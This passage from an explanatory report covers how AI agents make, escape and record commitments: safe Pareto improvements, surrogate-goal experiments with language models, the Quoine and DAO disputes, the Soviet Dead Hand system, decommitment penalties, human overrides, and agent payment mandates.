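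The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the commissions knew that a clash was really worth 1, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would be worse off.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise one could keep its army and invade. Programs that read each other's code can impose this condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided that the default gives each side at least what it could secure if the other did its worst.

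Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, one robot is tempted to steal a shared resource, so a second robot wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner binds it not to steal, the second can stop guarding. The owner must also adjust the robot's payoffs so that the change doesn't affect a separate dispute over which project the two robots pursue.

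An owner who is the only one able to make commitments might prefer to use that power to take a larger share. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may retaliate. They point to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A purely self-interested player would accept even a tiny share, but people often split the sum equally.

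Deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can design new options for their representatives. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards, and finds fast methods for some versions of the problem but not for others.

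### When agents would choose them

Agents might still not adopt a change that can't hurt anyone, because they may worry that showing a willingness to settle will weaken their position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this worry for agents that submit programs which read each other. Each agent maximises its expected payoff, but its beliefs about the other's program may be wrong.

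They add a renegotiation step to whatever program an agent would otherwise have used:

1. If the other program can also renegotiate, work out what would happen if both sides used their original programs.
2. If that outcome wastes value and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement.
3. Otherwise, follow the original program.

For instance, two countries on the verge of war could agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, the strong country would expect 70 from the lottery instead of 60 from war, and its rival would expect 30 instead of 20.

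DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding this step never lowers an agent's expected payoff if the agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs propose different improvements, the agent gets the same payoff as it would have without the step, and if they propose the same one, it does at least as well. An agent that adds the step whenever doing so doesn't lower its expected payoff will therefore always add it.

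However, the two sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both sides.

A deal is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without hurting the other. Each agent can safely add outcomes that give the other side no more than its worst efficient deal or what it would have got anyway, whichever is higher, because the other side has no reason to hold out for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if agents add these outcomes, each gets at least as much as in its own worst efficient deal.

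In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. One time is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite time, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. The theorem guarantees each principal at least 1.

In some disputes, the guarantee doesn't help. If the two sides in the database job haggle over a price between 60 and 100, the buyer's worst efficient deal is a price of 100, which leaves it with a gain of 0, the same as if the talks failed. The guarantee helps only when a breakdown would be worse than giving in completely, as in many wars. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents with some beliefs will accept deals that give them no more than this minimum.

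### Assumptions in doubt

DiGiovanni's agenda identifies three assumptions behind these results that need more work:

- **Agents commit independently.** In practice, one agent may announce its commitment early to influence another's. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives this, but researchers still need to check.
- **Agents don't expect punishment for renegotiating.** An agent might bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all, without looking at the details of their program. One of the published algorithms also makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this.
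- **Agents can verify what others would have done.** To be sure that its offer hasn't made the other side more aggressive, an agent must know how the other side's program would have responded without the offer.

Another danger is that protection against conflict encourages larger demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. Suppose an agent would demand 50% of a resource if it knew its counterpart would not agree to avoid a destructive fight, but demands 60% because the counterpart might agree. Once the agent is committed to 60% either way, agreeing doesn't seem to make the counterpart worse off, even though the possibility of agreement raised the demand. Researchers disagree about whether an arrangement must also prevent such increases.

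The order of decisions matters when an agent adopts a surrogate goal. If the agent adopts the goal before setting its demands, it will set them as if it had something to lose. If its principal sets the demands first, knowing that the threats will be harmless, the principal has less reason for restraint. A developer could also accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal by requiring human approval for any change to its goals. This rule is a sensible precaution, but the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had cut it off from its overseers.

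### A first test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) were the first to test whether language models can follow a surrogate goal, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

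The researchers first had to adjust the models' normal behaviour. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made matching the two responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to stop them from giving in to pointless threats.

They then compared four methods:

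- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it would to real ones.
- **The three-step method** asks a model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into the equivalent real one, and then has it respond to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
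- **The three-step method with a trained translator** also fine-tunes the model that does the translation.

The three-step method uses separate conversations so that the model making the decision sees only what looks like an ordinary threat. A model that knows the threat is harmless may be less likely to give in.

The researchers mainly measured how closely the model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the real one. They sampled 20 responses to each scenario, squared the difference between the two chances and averaged the results. They also checked for side effects, including in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The table gives the approximate changes for those scenarios in percentage points.

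| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 |
| **Three-step method** | Close second | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it leaves a message unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. The simple prompt substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

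The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. Newer models might follow the simple prompt more closely, but they might also infer sooner that burned money does their principal no harm.

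Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test whether an opponent would believe that the agent had the surrogate goal, so the experiment doesn't show that threateners would change their target. The agents could also do nothing except give in or refuse. In real disputes they would have other options, and it may be unclear how to apply these to the surrogate threat. For example, a restaurant owner who expects damaging rumours could run advertisements to counter them, but has no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

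## Mistaken and rigid commitments, and ways out of them

An agent can also do harm by keeping a commitment that its principal no longer wants, or never wanted. No contract covers every event, so anyone who binds an agent should decide in advance how the agent, or the people behind it, can get out of the commitment.

Three different faults can make a commitment harmful:

- **The terms were wrong from the start.** The database contract should release the payment if a sample contains no more than five errors, but someone typed 50.
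- **The world changed.** The supplier's cost jumps from 60 to 130 after it has signed.
- **The agent misread its principal's wishes.** The buyer asked its agent to have the customer list tidied, and the agent ordered the removal of everyone who had bought nothing for a year.

If both parties can see that a term is wrong, they can often correct it, because neither bargained for it. A change in circumstances is nobody's mistake, so the party that wants to leave should compensate the other. A misreading by the buyer's agent is harder to excuse, because the supplier saw only a clear order. If buyers could cancel for free by saying their agents had misunderstood, nobody could rely on any agent's promise. The buyer would do better to check the final terms before its agent commits.

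### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mistake could undo contracts that trading programs had made with each other overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program did about 98% of the market-making there, which means keeping up a supply of offers to buy and sell. The trouble developed over six days:

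1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and no alert went out because the alert was switched off.
2. Other traders gradually used up the remaining orders. On 19 April, Quoine's system concluded from the thin market that two customers who were trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
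3. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program normally worked from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders to read, it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoins at the market rate. Quoine's system sold about 3,000 bitcoins on behalf of one customer who had only about 13.5. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

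Quoine's terms of use made a filled order irreversible. In a risk statement on its website, Quoine reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it hadn't given users enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract. Quoine therefore also had to argue that the trades were invalid because its customers would never knowingly have paid such a price.

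Four of the five judges rejected this argument. They held that the customers were not mistaken about the terms, since both programs had worked as written. The customers' error was to assume that the exchange would not fail.

The majority added that a mistake by one side matters only if the other side knew of it, or should have known. B2C2's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the judges looked at what its programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the trades. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm in freak conditions, so the trades stood. The majority also pointed out that the traders could have bargained for a right to review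 trades but had not.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, because B2C2 would lose only a windfall and nobody else had yet acquired the bitcoins. He thought a court could refuse to undo the trades if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer.

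The majority's test suits programs whose prices a person chose, but no programmer decides what an agent built on a language model will charge, and the agent may answer the same message differently on different days. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

Principals can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a right to cancel into the contract. For example, the contract could let either side cancel a trade within 24 hours if the price was more than twice, or less than half, the last market price. They need to agree on this in advance. B2C2's trades moved bitcoins from one side to the other without destroying any value, so B2C2 had nothing to gain from agreeing to reverse them afterwards.

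### A withdrawal that the code allowed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker discovered that the program paid out a withdrawal before it updated the balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. The attacker drained ether worth roughly $60 million by requesting new withdrawals before the previous ones had finished.

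The fund's own rules slowed the attacker down. The ether had gone into an offshoot of The DAO, and Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users that the attacker couldn't withdraw it for about 27 days. The Ethereum community debated a remedy for slightly longer than that. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, conceded that writing safe smart contracts took far more effort than developers had expected, and that agreeing on a remedy took a surprising amount of debate. In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the Ethereum Foundation said that "no decision is the right one" and left the choice to the community.

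On 20 July, new software moved about 12 million ether from offshoots of The DAO into a program that repaid investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners, the operators who add transactions to the blockchain, had adopted the change.

Opponents argued that on a blockchain "code is law", so the community should not have changed the outcome. Fortune (2016) reports that they also complained of conflicts of interest. A minority kept using the original ledger under the name Ethereum Classic, while in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) the foundation committed its resources to the altered one. The attacker's withdrawal stood only on the original ledger.

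The dispute resembles the one in *Quoine*. Those who kept the old ledger held investors to what the program did, just as the majority there held the traders to their programs. Most of the community instead went by what any investor would have understood.

Few victims of faulty code can expect such a rescue. The attacker held about 4% of Ethereum, which was then worth about $1.5 billion in total, and that was enough to threaten everyone who used it. A buyer that loses 80 to a bug won't persuade most of a blockchain's operators to rewrite the ledger. At the time, Buterin advised keeping contracts below about $10 million until developers had better tools. He made an exception for systems whose value rests on agreement among people outside the blockchain, because those people can agree to repair them.

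### A guarantee of retaliation

In the 1970s, Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that the country could strike back even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how much of it was automatic.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with people who designed and ran the system. In a crisis, the general staff would activate it by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would compose a launch order and transmit it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could fire without local crews. A small team at the station would perform some mechanical steps, and the rest was automatic.

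In other accounts, a person makes the final decision. *The Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes a Wired article that describes Perimeter as giving launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. A blog post, *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), cites the Russian nuclear expert Pavel Podvig, who wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic version. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the people in the bunker had a choice. A crew that only carries out mechanical steps can't be counted as a safeguard.

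They also disagree about its purpose. The obvious purpose was to deter an American attack, but the Soviets kept the system secret, and a threat deters only those who know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that makes this point. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two of Wired's sources said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. Leaders who were sure they could retaliate later had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If so, the rigid commitment to retaliate gave them more time to think before launching.

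That benefit depends on the system recognising an attack correctly. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to accidental nuclear war. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

### A price for leaving

In most commercial agreements, the parties can agree in advance on a penalty that either side may pay to leave. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) studied such contracts in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, with a decommitment penalty set for each side. A party that pays its penalty to the other can leave without giving a reason. The price of the job is then no longer due, so a supplier that leaves after receiving the 80 must return it and pay the penalty.

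Suppose the supplier's cost has risen to 130. If it performs, it loses 50 and the buyer gains 20, for a combined loss of 30. If it leaves, there is no combined loss, because the penalty only moves money from the supplier to the buyer. The supplier prefers to leave if the penalty is below 50, and a penalty of at least 20 leaves the buyer as well off as the finished database would, or better. So if the penalty is at least 20 but below 50, the supplier leaves and the buyer is no worse off.

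A penalty that is too low has the opposite fault. Suppose the supplier's cost is still 60, but another customer offers a job that would earn it 30 instead of 20. If the penalty is 5, the supplier gains 10 by switching, pays the 5, and ends up 5 better off. The buyer loses the 20 it expected and receives 5, so it is 15 worse off. Together they are 10 worse off.

The best penalty for the supplier is therefore 20, the amount the buyer stands to gain from the deal. The table shows how the supplier would respond to a rise in its costs under different penalties.

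| Supplier's penalty | Supplier leaves if its cost exceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 85 | It abandons some jobs that are still worth doing |
| **20** | 100 | It leaves only when the job costs more than it is worth |
| **50** | 130 | It completes some jobs that waste value |

The buyer's penalty should likewise equal the supplier's gain, which is also 20 at a price of 80. At a price of 95, the supplier's penalty should be 5 and the buyer's 35. So Sandholm and Lesser recommend that the parties bargain over the price and then adjust the penalties to fit it.

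The usual alternative to an exit penalty is a contingency clause, which changes what each side owes if a stated event occurs. These clauses face the problems that keep most contracts incomplete, including events nobody foresaw and costs only the supplier can see. An exit penalty doesn't require a list of events, and a supplier that has to pay 20 to leave gains nothing by lying about its costs.

The option to leave can also make a deal worth signing. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a customer needs a job done, and it and a supplier must decide on a contract before either knows its best alternative. The customer's alternative will cost it between 0 and 100, and the supplier's will pay between 0 and 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. The customer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

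Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the customer and 20 for the supplier. The customer's expected cost falls from 50 to 45.8, and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to 61.7. Both gain because each has secured a fairly good deal but can still leave it for a much better one.

A follow-up article, *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002), describes such contracts as a way to backtrack. An agent can accept one job hoping to find others that go with it, and back out if they don't appear. This is risky if the penalties are wrong. Experiments in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) showed that the method's efficiency depends heavily on how the parties set the penalties. An agent that misjudges its alternatives may also sign a contract that only seems profitable.

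### When each side waits for the other to leave

A party that wants to leave may hold on because the other might leave first. It would then be free without paying and would collect a penalty too. In the last example, a supplier that ignored this possibility would leave for any job that paid more than 72.5, the price plus its penalty. But suppose it must announce its decision first, and the customer will leave with probability p if the supplier stays. The supplier then leaves only if its alternative pays more than

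price + (supplier's penalty + p × customer's penalty) / (1 − p).

With p at 22.5%, this comes to 87. So the supplier turns down work that pays between 72.5 and 87, which it would have accepted if it had been sure the customer would stay.

Sometimes both parties want to leave. Suppose the database job now costs the supplier 130, and the buyer has lost so many customers that the finished job is worth only 40 to it. Each can leave for a penalty of 20, and the penalties cancel if both leave. The supplier's payoff comes first.

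| | Buyer leaves | Buyer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier leaves** | 0, 0 | −20, 20 |
| **Supplier stays** | 20, −20 | −50, −40 |

The supplier does better to wait if it thinks the buyer is more than 60% likely to leave, and the buyer does better to wait if it thinks the supplier is more than 50% likely to leave. If both overestimate these chances and wait, the supplier completes a job that costs 130 and is worth 40. They could agree to cancel without either paying, but each may keep quiet about its troubles in the hope of collecting 20.

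Sandholm and Lesser prove that penalties can benefit both sides despite this kind of delay. They recommend that the parties announce their decisions in a fixed order, because the last one then has no reason to wait. Without a trusted third party to enforce the order, each will try to go last so that it can decide to stay once it sees the other leave. To prevent this, each can send its decision encrypted and reveal the key only after receiving the other's message.

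They also suggest penalties that rise with time, because agents might otherwise sign and leave the same deals over and over. A rising penalty also suits the database job. On the first day the buyer can easily find another supplier, so a penalty of 5 may be enough. Once the buyer has spent 15 on preparations that are useful only with this database, the supplier's departure costs the buyer 35.

### Other exits

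Penalties are one of several ways out, and a contract can combine them.

| Exit | Who uses it | Faults it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decommitment penalty** | Either party alone | Changes in costs or alternatives | A badly set price, or no money to pay it |
| **Renegotiation** | Both parties together | Any fault that wastes value | Either side can hold out |
| **Expiry date** | Nobody, because it is automatic | Terms that have gone out of date | A party can stall until the date |
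| **Cap on pledges** | Nobody, because it is automatic | Errors that no one has noticed | Small pledges can add up |
| **Human override** | A principal or a neutral person | Errors that are obvious to a person | The person may be absent, slow or too trusting |

**Renegotiation** needs no clause in the contract. When the supplier's cost rises to 130, it would pay up to 50 to be released and the buyer would accept anything above 20, so they have 30 to share. But the buyer's agent can hold out for 49, and the supplier may have to start work while they argue. Renegotiation also fails when a mistake has given one side a windfall, as in *Quoine*. Experiments show little about how well AI agents would renegotiate, because neither ContractSim nor CT-Bench let them do so once performance had begun.

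**Expiry dates** force a principal to review old instructions. Boonen had set B2C2's emergency price by June 2016, about ten months before it took effect. But a short expiry can also cause problems: if the supplier's commitment lapses on Friday, a buyer that has prepared for delivery on Saturday can no longer count on it.

**Caps** limit the damage even when no one is monitoring the agent. If Quoine's system had blocked sales of more bitcoins than a customer owned, the customer with 13.5 could not have lost 3,000. A limit on price would have prevented the trades entirely. A cap should cover the agent's total pledges, because an agent with a limit of 100 per contract can still pledge 5,000 across 50 contracts. Caps burden an honest agent less than the other exits do, because commitments below the limit stay as firm as before.

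**A human override** lets a person stop the agent, but stopping the agent does not by itself release its principal from the commitment. Quoine's staff could reverse the trades on their own system, but this didn't free the company from its contract. It can also be useful for parties to choose such an arrangement. The supplier's manager may halt its agent at any moment, but if that breaks the deal, the supplier pays the penalty of 20. The manager keeps control, and the buyer can still rely on getting either the database or its money.

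### Why an easy exit weakens the commitment

If the supplier's manager could cancel without penalty, the supplier would leave whenever its cost rose above 80 or a slightly better job came along. The buyer would know this and hesitate to prepare for the work. The option to cancel makes a promise more humane but less reliable, and the size of the penalty sets the balance.

Threats become weaker in the same way. The buyer in the earlier example pays only if it puts the chance of deletion above 60%, so it refuses if it believes someone at the supplier would stop the deletion half the time. A threatener therefore has a reason to remove people from the process. According to a passage in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a doomsday machine gives deterrence the best chance of working, but if deterrence fails, it kills too many people too automatically, with no human to make the final decision.

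A threat can remain believable even when a human can override it. The supplier could keep its manager in charge but post a deposit that it forfeits if the manager backs down. Since deleting the records costs the supplier 10, a deposit slightly above 10 would make the threat believable again. Whoever holds deposits should therefore check what commitments the deposits secure.

An override also works only if the person uses it. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on military AI, credits the outcome to Petrov in particular being the human in the loop. It would be unwise to count on another operator doing the same, because researchers have found that people in aviation and medicine often trust automated systems too much. The better a system usually works, the less closely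 its operators tend to check it. How far this raises the danger in nuclear command is still unclear.

A principal who approves an agent's contracts one by one could fall into the same habit. After approving several hundred sensible contracts, the principal may click through one that deletes half the customers without reading it. It helps if the agent asks for approval only rarely and shows the consequence ("this removes 4,000 customers") instead of the full text. In *Quoine*, people recognised the error as soon as they saw the prices, but nobody was looking when the trades went through at midnight.

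### Choosing an exit

The right exits depend mainly on how much is at stake and whether anyone can reverse the result.

1. **List what nobody can undo.** A bank can return a payment, but nobody can recall a leaked passport or restore a deleted file that has no backup. Where possible, make the step reversible first, for example by taking a copy.
2. **For small, reversible deals, use automatic limits.** A cap and a short expiry date are enough. In a job with a joint gain of 40, a lawyer's review would cost more than it could save.
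3. **For large, reversible deals, delay the final step.** Hold the money or goods for a fixed period, and let either side cancel if the price is far from the market. Make sure someone looks during that period, and that nobody can resell the goods before it ends.
4. **For small, irreversible actions, limit the total.** One wrongly deleted record may not matter, but an agent can repeat the error thousands of times in a night.
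5. **For large, irreversible actions, leave the last decision to a person.** Give that person the authority to refuse, enough time, and information that doesn't come from the agent. If the commitment would be worthless with a person in charge, the safest choice is not to make it.
6. **Set the penalty at the other side's loss.** Collect it as a deposit, and raise it as the other side comes to depend on the deal.
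7. **Agree on every exit before signing.** Quoine's cancellation rule failed because it was on the website but not in the contract.
8. **Test the exits.** Plant an absurd contract among the ordinary ones and see whether the cap blocks it, the alert goes off and the reviewer refuses it.

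## Recording which agent promised what, and for whom

An exit penalty of 20 is worthless to the buyer if the buyer can't show which agent owed it the database, or who is responsible for that agent. Tracing a breach requires establishing who promised what to whom, on what condition and with whose authority, and what happened next. Saved messages may contain all of this and still leave it unclear, especially once agents pass work to one another.

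### A notation for promises

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) proposed a standard form for such records. A commitment has a debtor who makes the promise, a creditor who receives it, and a result the debtor must bring about. It also has a context group, such as the marketplace where the debtor and creditor met, which hears their disputes. Each commitment has its own name so other commitments can refer to it.

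In course slides, Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, uses a later form that separates the condition from the result:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

The database promise becomes C(supplier, buyer, the buyer pays 80, a clean file arrives by Friday). The 1999 article lists six operations on a commitment and who may perform them:

- **Create.** The debtor makes the promise.
- **Discharge.** The debtor brings about the result. Announcing that it has done so is not enough.
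- **Cancel.** The debtor withdraws, if the group's rules allow it.
- **Release.** The creditor or the group lets the debtor off.
- **Delegate.** A new debtor takes over the promise, either by its own act or by the group's.
- **Assign.** The creditor, if it has permission, or the group transfers the benefit to a new creditor.

Singh wants the result of a commitment to be a fact about the world, not an opinion. Committing to make the sky green is different from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, "at most five errors in a sample of 500" is a different promise from "the buyer's agent is satisfied", and the record should show which one the supplier made.

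Whether a cancellation violates a commitment also depends on its timing. In the life cycle set out in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor violates a commitment by cancelling it after the condition is met, whereas cancelling earlier just ends it. A supplier that withdraws on Monday, before the buyer has paid, therefore commits no violation, but it does if it withdraws on Tuesday after receiving the 80.

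### When the supplier passes the work on

Suppose the supplier's agent finds a third agent, the cleaner, that will do the job for 50. A full record might look like the one below, where the last three rows are alternative endings.

| Event | Operation | What the record now shows |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier promises a clean file if the buyer pays 80 | Create | The supplier will owe the file once the buyer pays |
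| The buyer pays | The condition is met | The supplier owes the file |
| The cleaner takes over the promise | Delegate | The cleaner owes the buyer the file, and the supplier answers for it if the cleaner fails |
| The buyer sells its business | Assign | The cleaner owes the file to the new owner |
| The file arrives on Thursday | Discharge | Nobody owes anything |
| The new owner no longer wants the file | Release | Nobody owes anything, and nobody is at fault |
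| Friday passes with no file | None | The cleaner has broken the promise, and the supplier must answer for it |

The supplier remains responsible because the marketplace chose that rule. The 1999 article says only that delegation shifts the role of debtor to another agent. The 2019 slides add that the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible", and note that Singh's own work treats delegation this way. Another marketplace could release the supplier entirely, so its rules need to specify whether the supplier remains responsible before anyone delegates.

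The supplier could also stay bound by its promise to the buyer and hire the cleaner under a separate promise, which the cleaner owes only to the supplier: C(cleaner, supplier, the supplier pays 50, a clean file arrives by Thursday).

Suppose nobody recorded which of these the agents chose, and the file never arrives. The supplier's agent claims that the cleaner took over the promise and that the buyer accepted this by sending the cleaner the customer records. The cleaner replies that it dealt only with the supplier, which never paid the 50. The buyer has a receipt for 80, but each agent says the other is responsible. If the supplier's operator has already deleted its agent, the buyer can only ask the cleaner, which may never have promised the buyer anything.

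With both promises on record, it is easy to see that the supplier broke its promise, since the buyer had paid. The cleaner's promise never fell due because the supplier didn't pay the cleaner. If the supplier had paid the cleaner the 50, the buyer would still have a claim against the supplier, and the supplier would have one against the cleaner.

### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

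Singh's notation names the agents but doesn't show whether anyone authorized them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of record that could help.

**Identity binding** checks who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only when someone has a valid claim.

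**A certificate** contains a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. The claim's reliability depends on whoever checks it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

**An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. This matters because two copies of the same model can work for different people and behave differently. An ID can also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would show that the supplier had created the cleaner. The access tokens that websites now issue to software can't do this, because each works with a single service and doesn't cover dealings between agents.

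### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies need a narrower kind of record, which shows that a user allowed an agent to spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, supplies this through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has approved. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase works when the user is away. Applied to the database job, the steps would be:

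1. The buyer's agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The buyer confirms this with, say, a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls.
2. This produces two "open" mandates. One limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the other sets the budget and the means of payment.
3. The agent finds the supplier, which signs an offer to do the job for 80.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact offer.
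5. The supplier and the payment companies check that the offer falls within the buyer's limits, and return signed receipts.

Ordinary fixed code must do the checking, even if a language model handles the rest of a company's side. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates and receipts can together serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how to pass mandates from one shopping agent to another.

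| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity binding** | Which person or company stands behind the agent | Whether they approved this deal |
| **Certificate** | That someone vouched for the agent | Whether they checked, and whether the agent has changed since |
| **Agent ID** | Which copy of the agent acted | Whether someone had stolen the ID |
| **Open mandate** | The limits the user approved | Whether the agent understood what the user wanted |
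| **Closed mandate** | That the user or the agent approved this purchase | Whether it was a sensible purchase |
| **Receipts** | That the seller and the payment company accepted the order | Whether the goods arrived |

AP2 doesn't certify who the agent is either. According to Eco, a digital-currency company, that is the job of a separate system from Visa.

The gap between an agent's authority and its understanding of the user's wishes is the hardest to close. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counter-offer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman points out that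 a signature can't show that the agent read the user's wishes correctly, served the user's interests or was free of outside incentives.

Better mandates would solve part of this problem. A limit on dates would have prevented the flight booking, and Wagman suggests recording priorities and instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The user still has to think of each one in advance, as with any contract. No mandate would show the user that the hotel had paid to be at the top of the agent's list.

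### How far these records are in use

In late 2026, most of this is new or still being tested. OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents on 13 November, at first only for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items and the total before approving. The harder problem of proving what an absent user wanted therefore doesn't yet arise. Steele adds that some retailers ban AI agents.

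In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion system, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google so that banks and merchants can check for themselves what a user approved. Lumar's *AP2*, a status page from a company that tests websites, still rated the protocol as in "early pilots" in late July, with no independent measurements of its use.

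Agents already buy things through other systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, reports real deployments at Mastercard and Visa but hesitation whenever the stakes are high. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that none of the many competing standards will win. If the buyer, supplier and cleaner each use a different standard, somebody will have to piece the chain together by hand.

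### Reputation when names are cheap

A record of kept and broken promises can deter cheating as well as settle disputes. If other buyers can read the record, a supplier that takes the 80 and disappears loses future work, unless it can come back under a new name.

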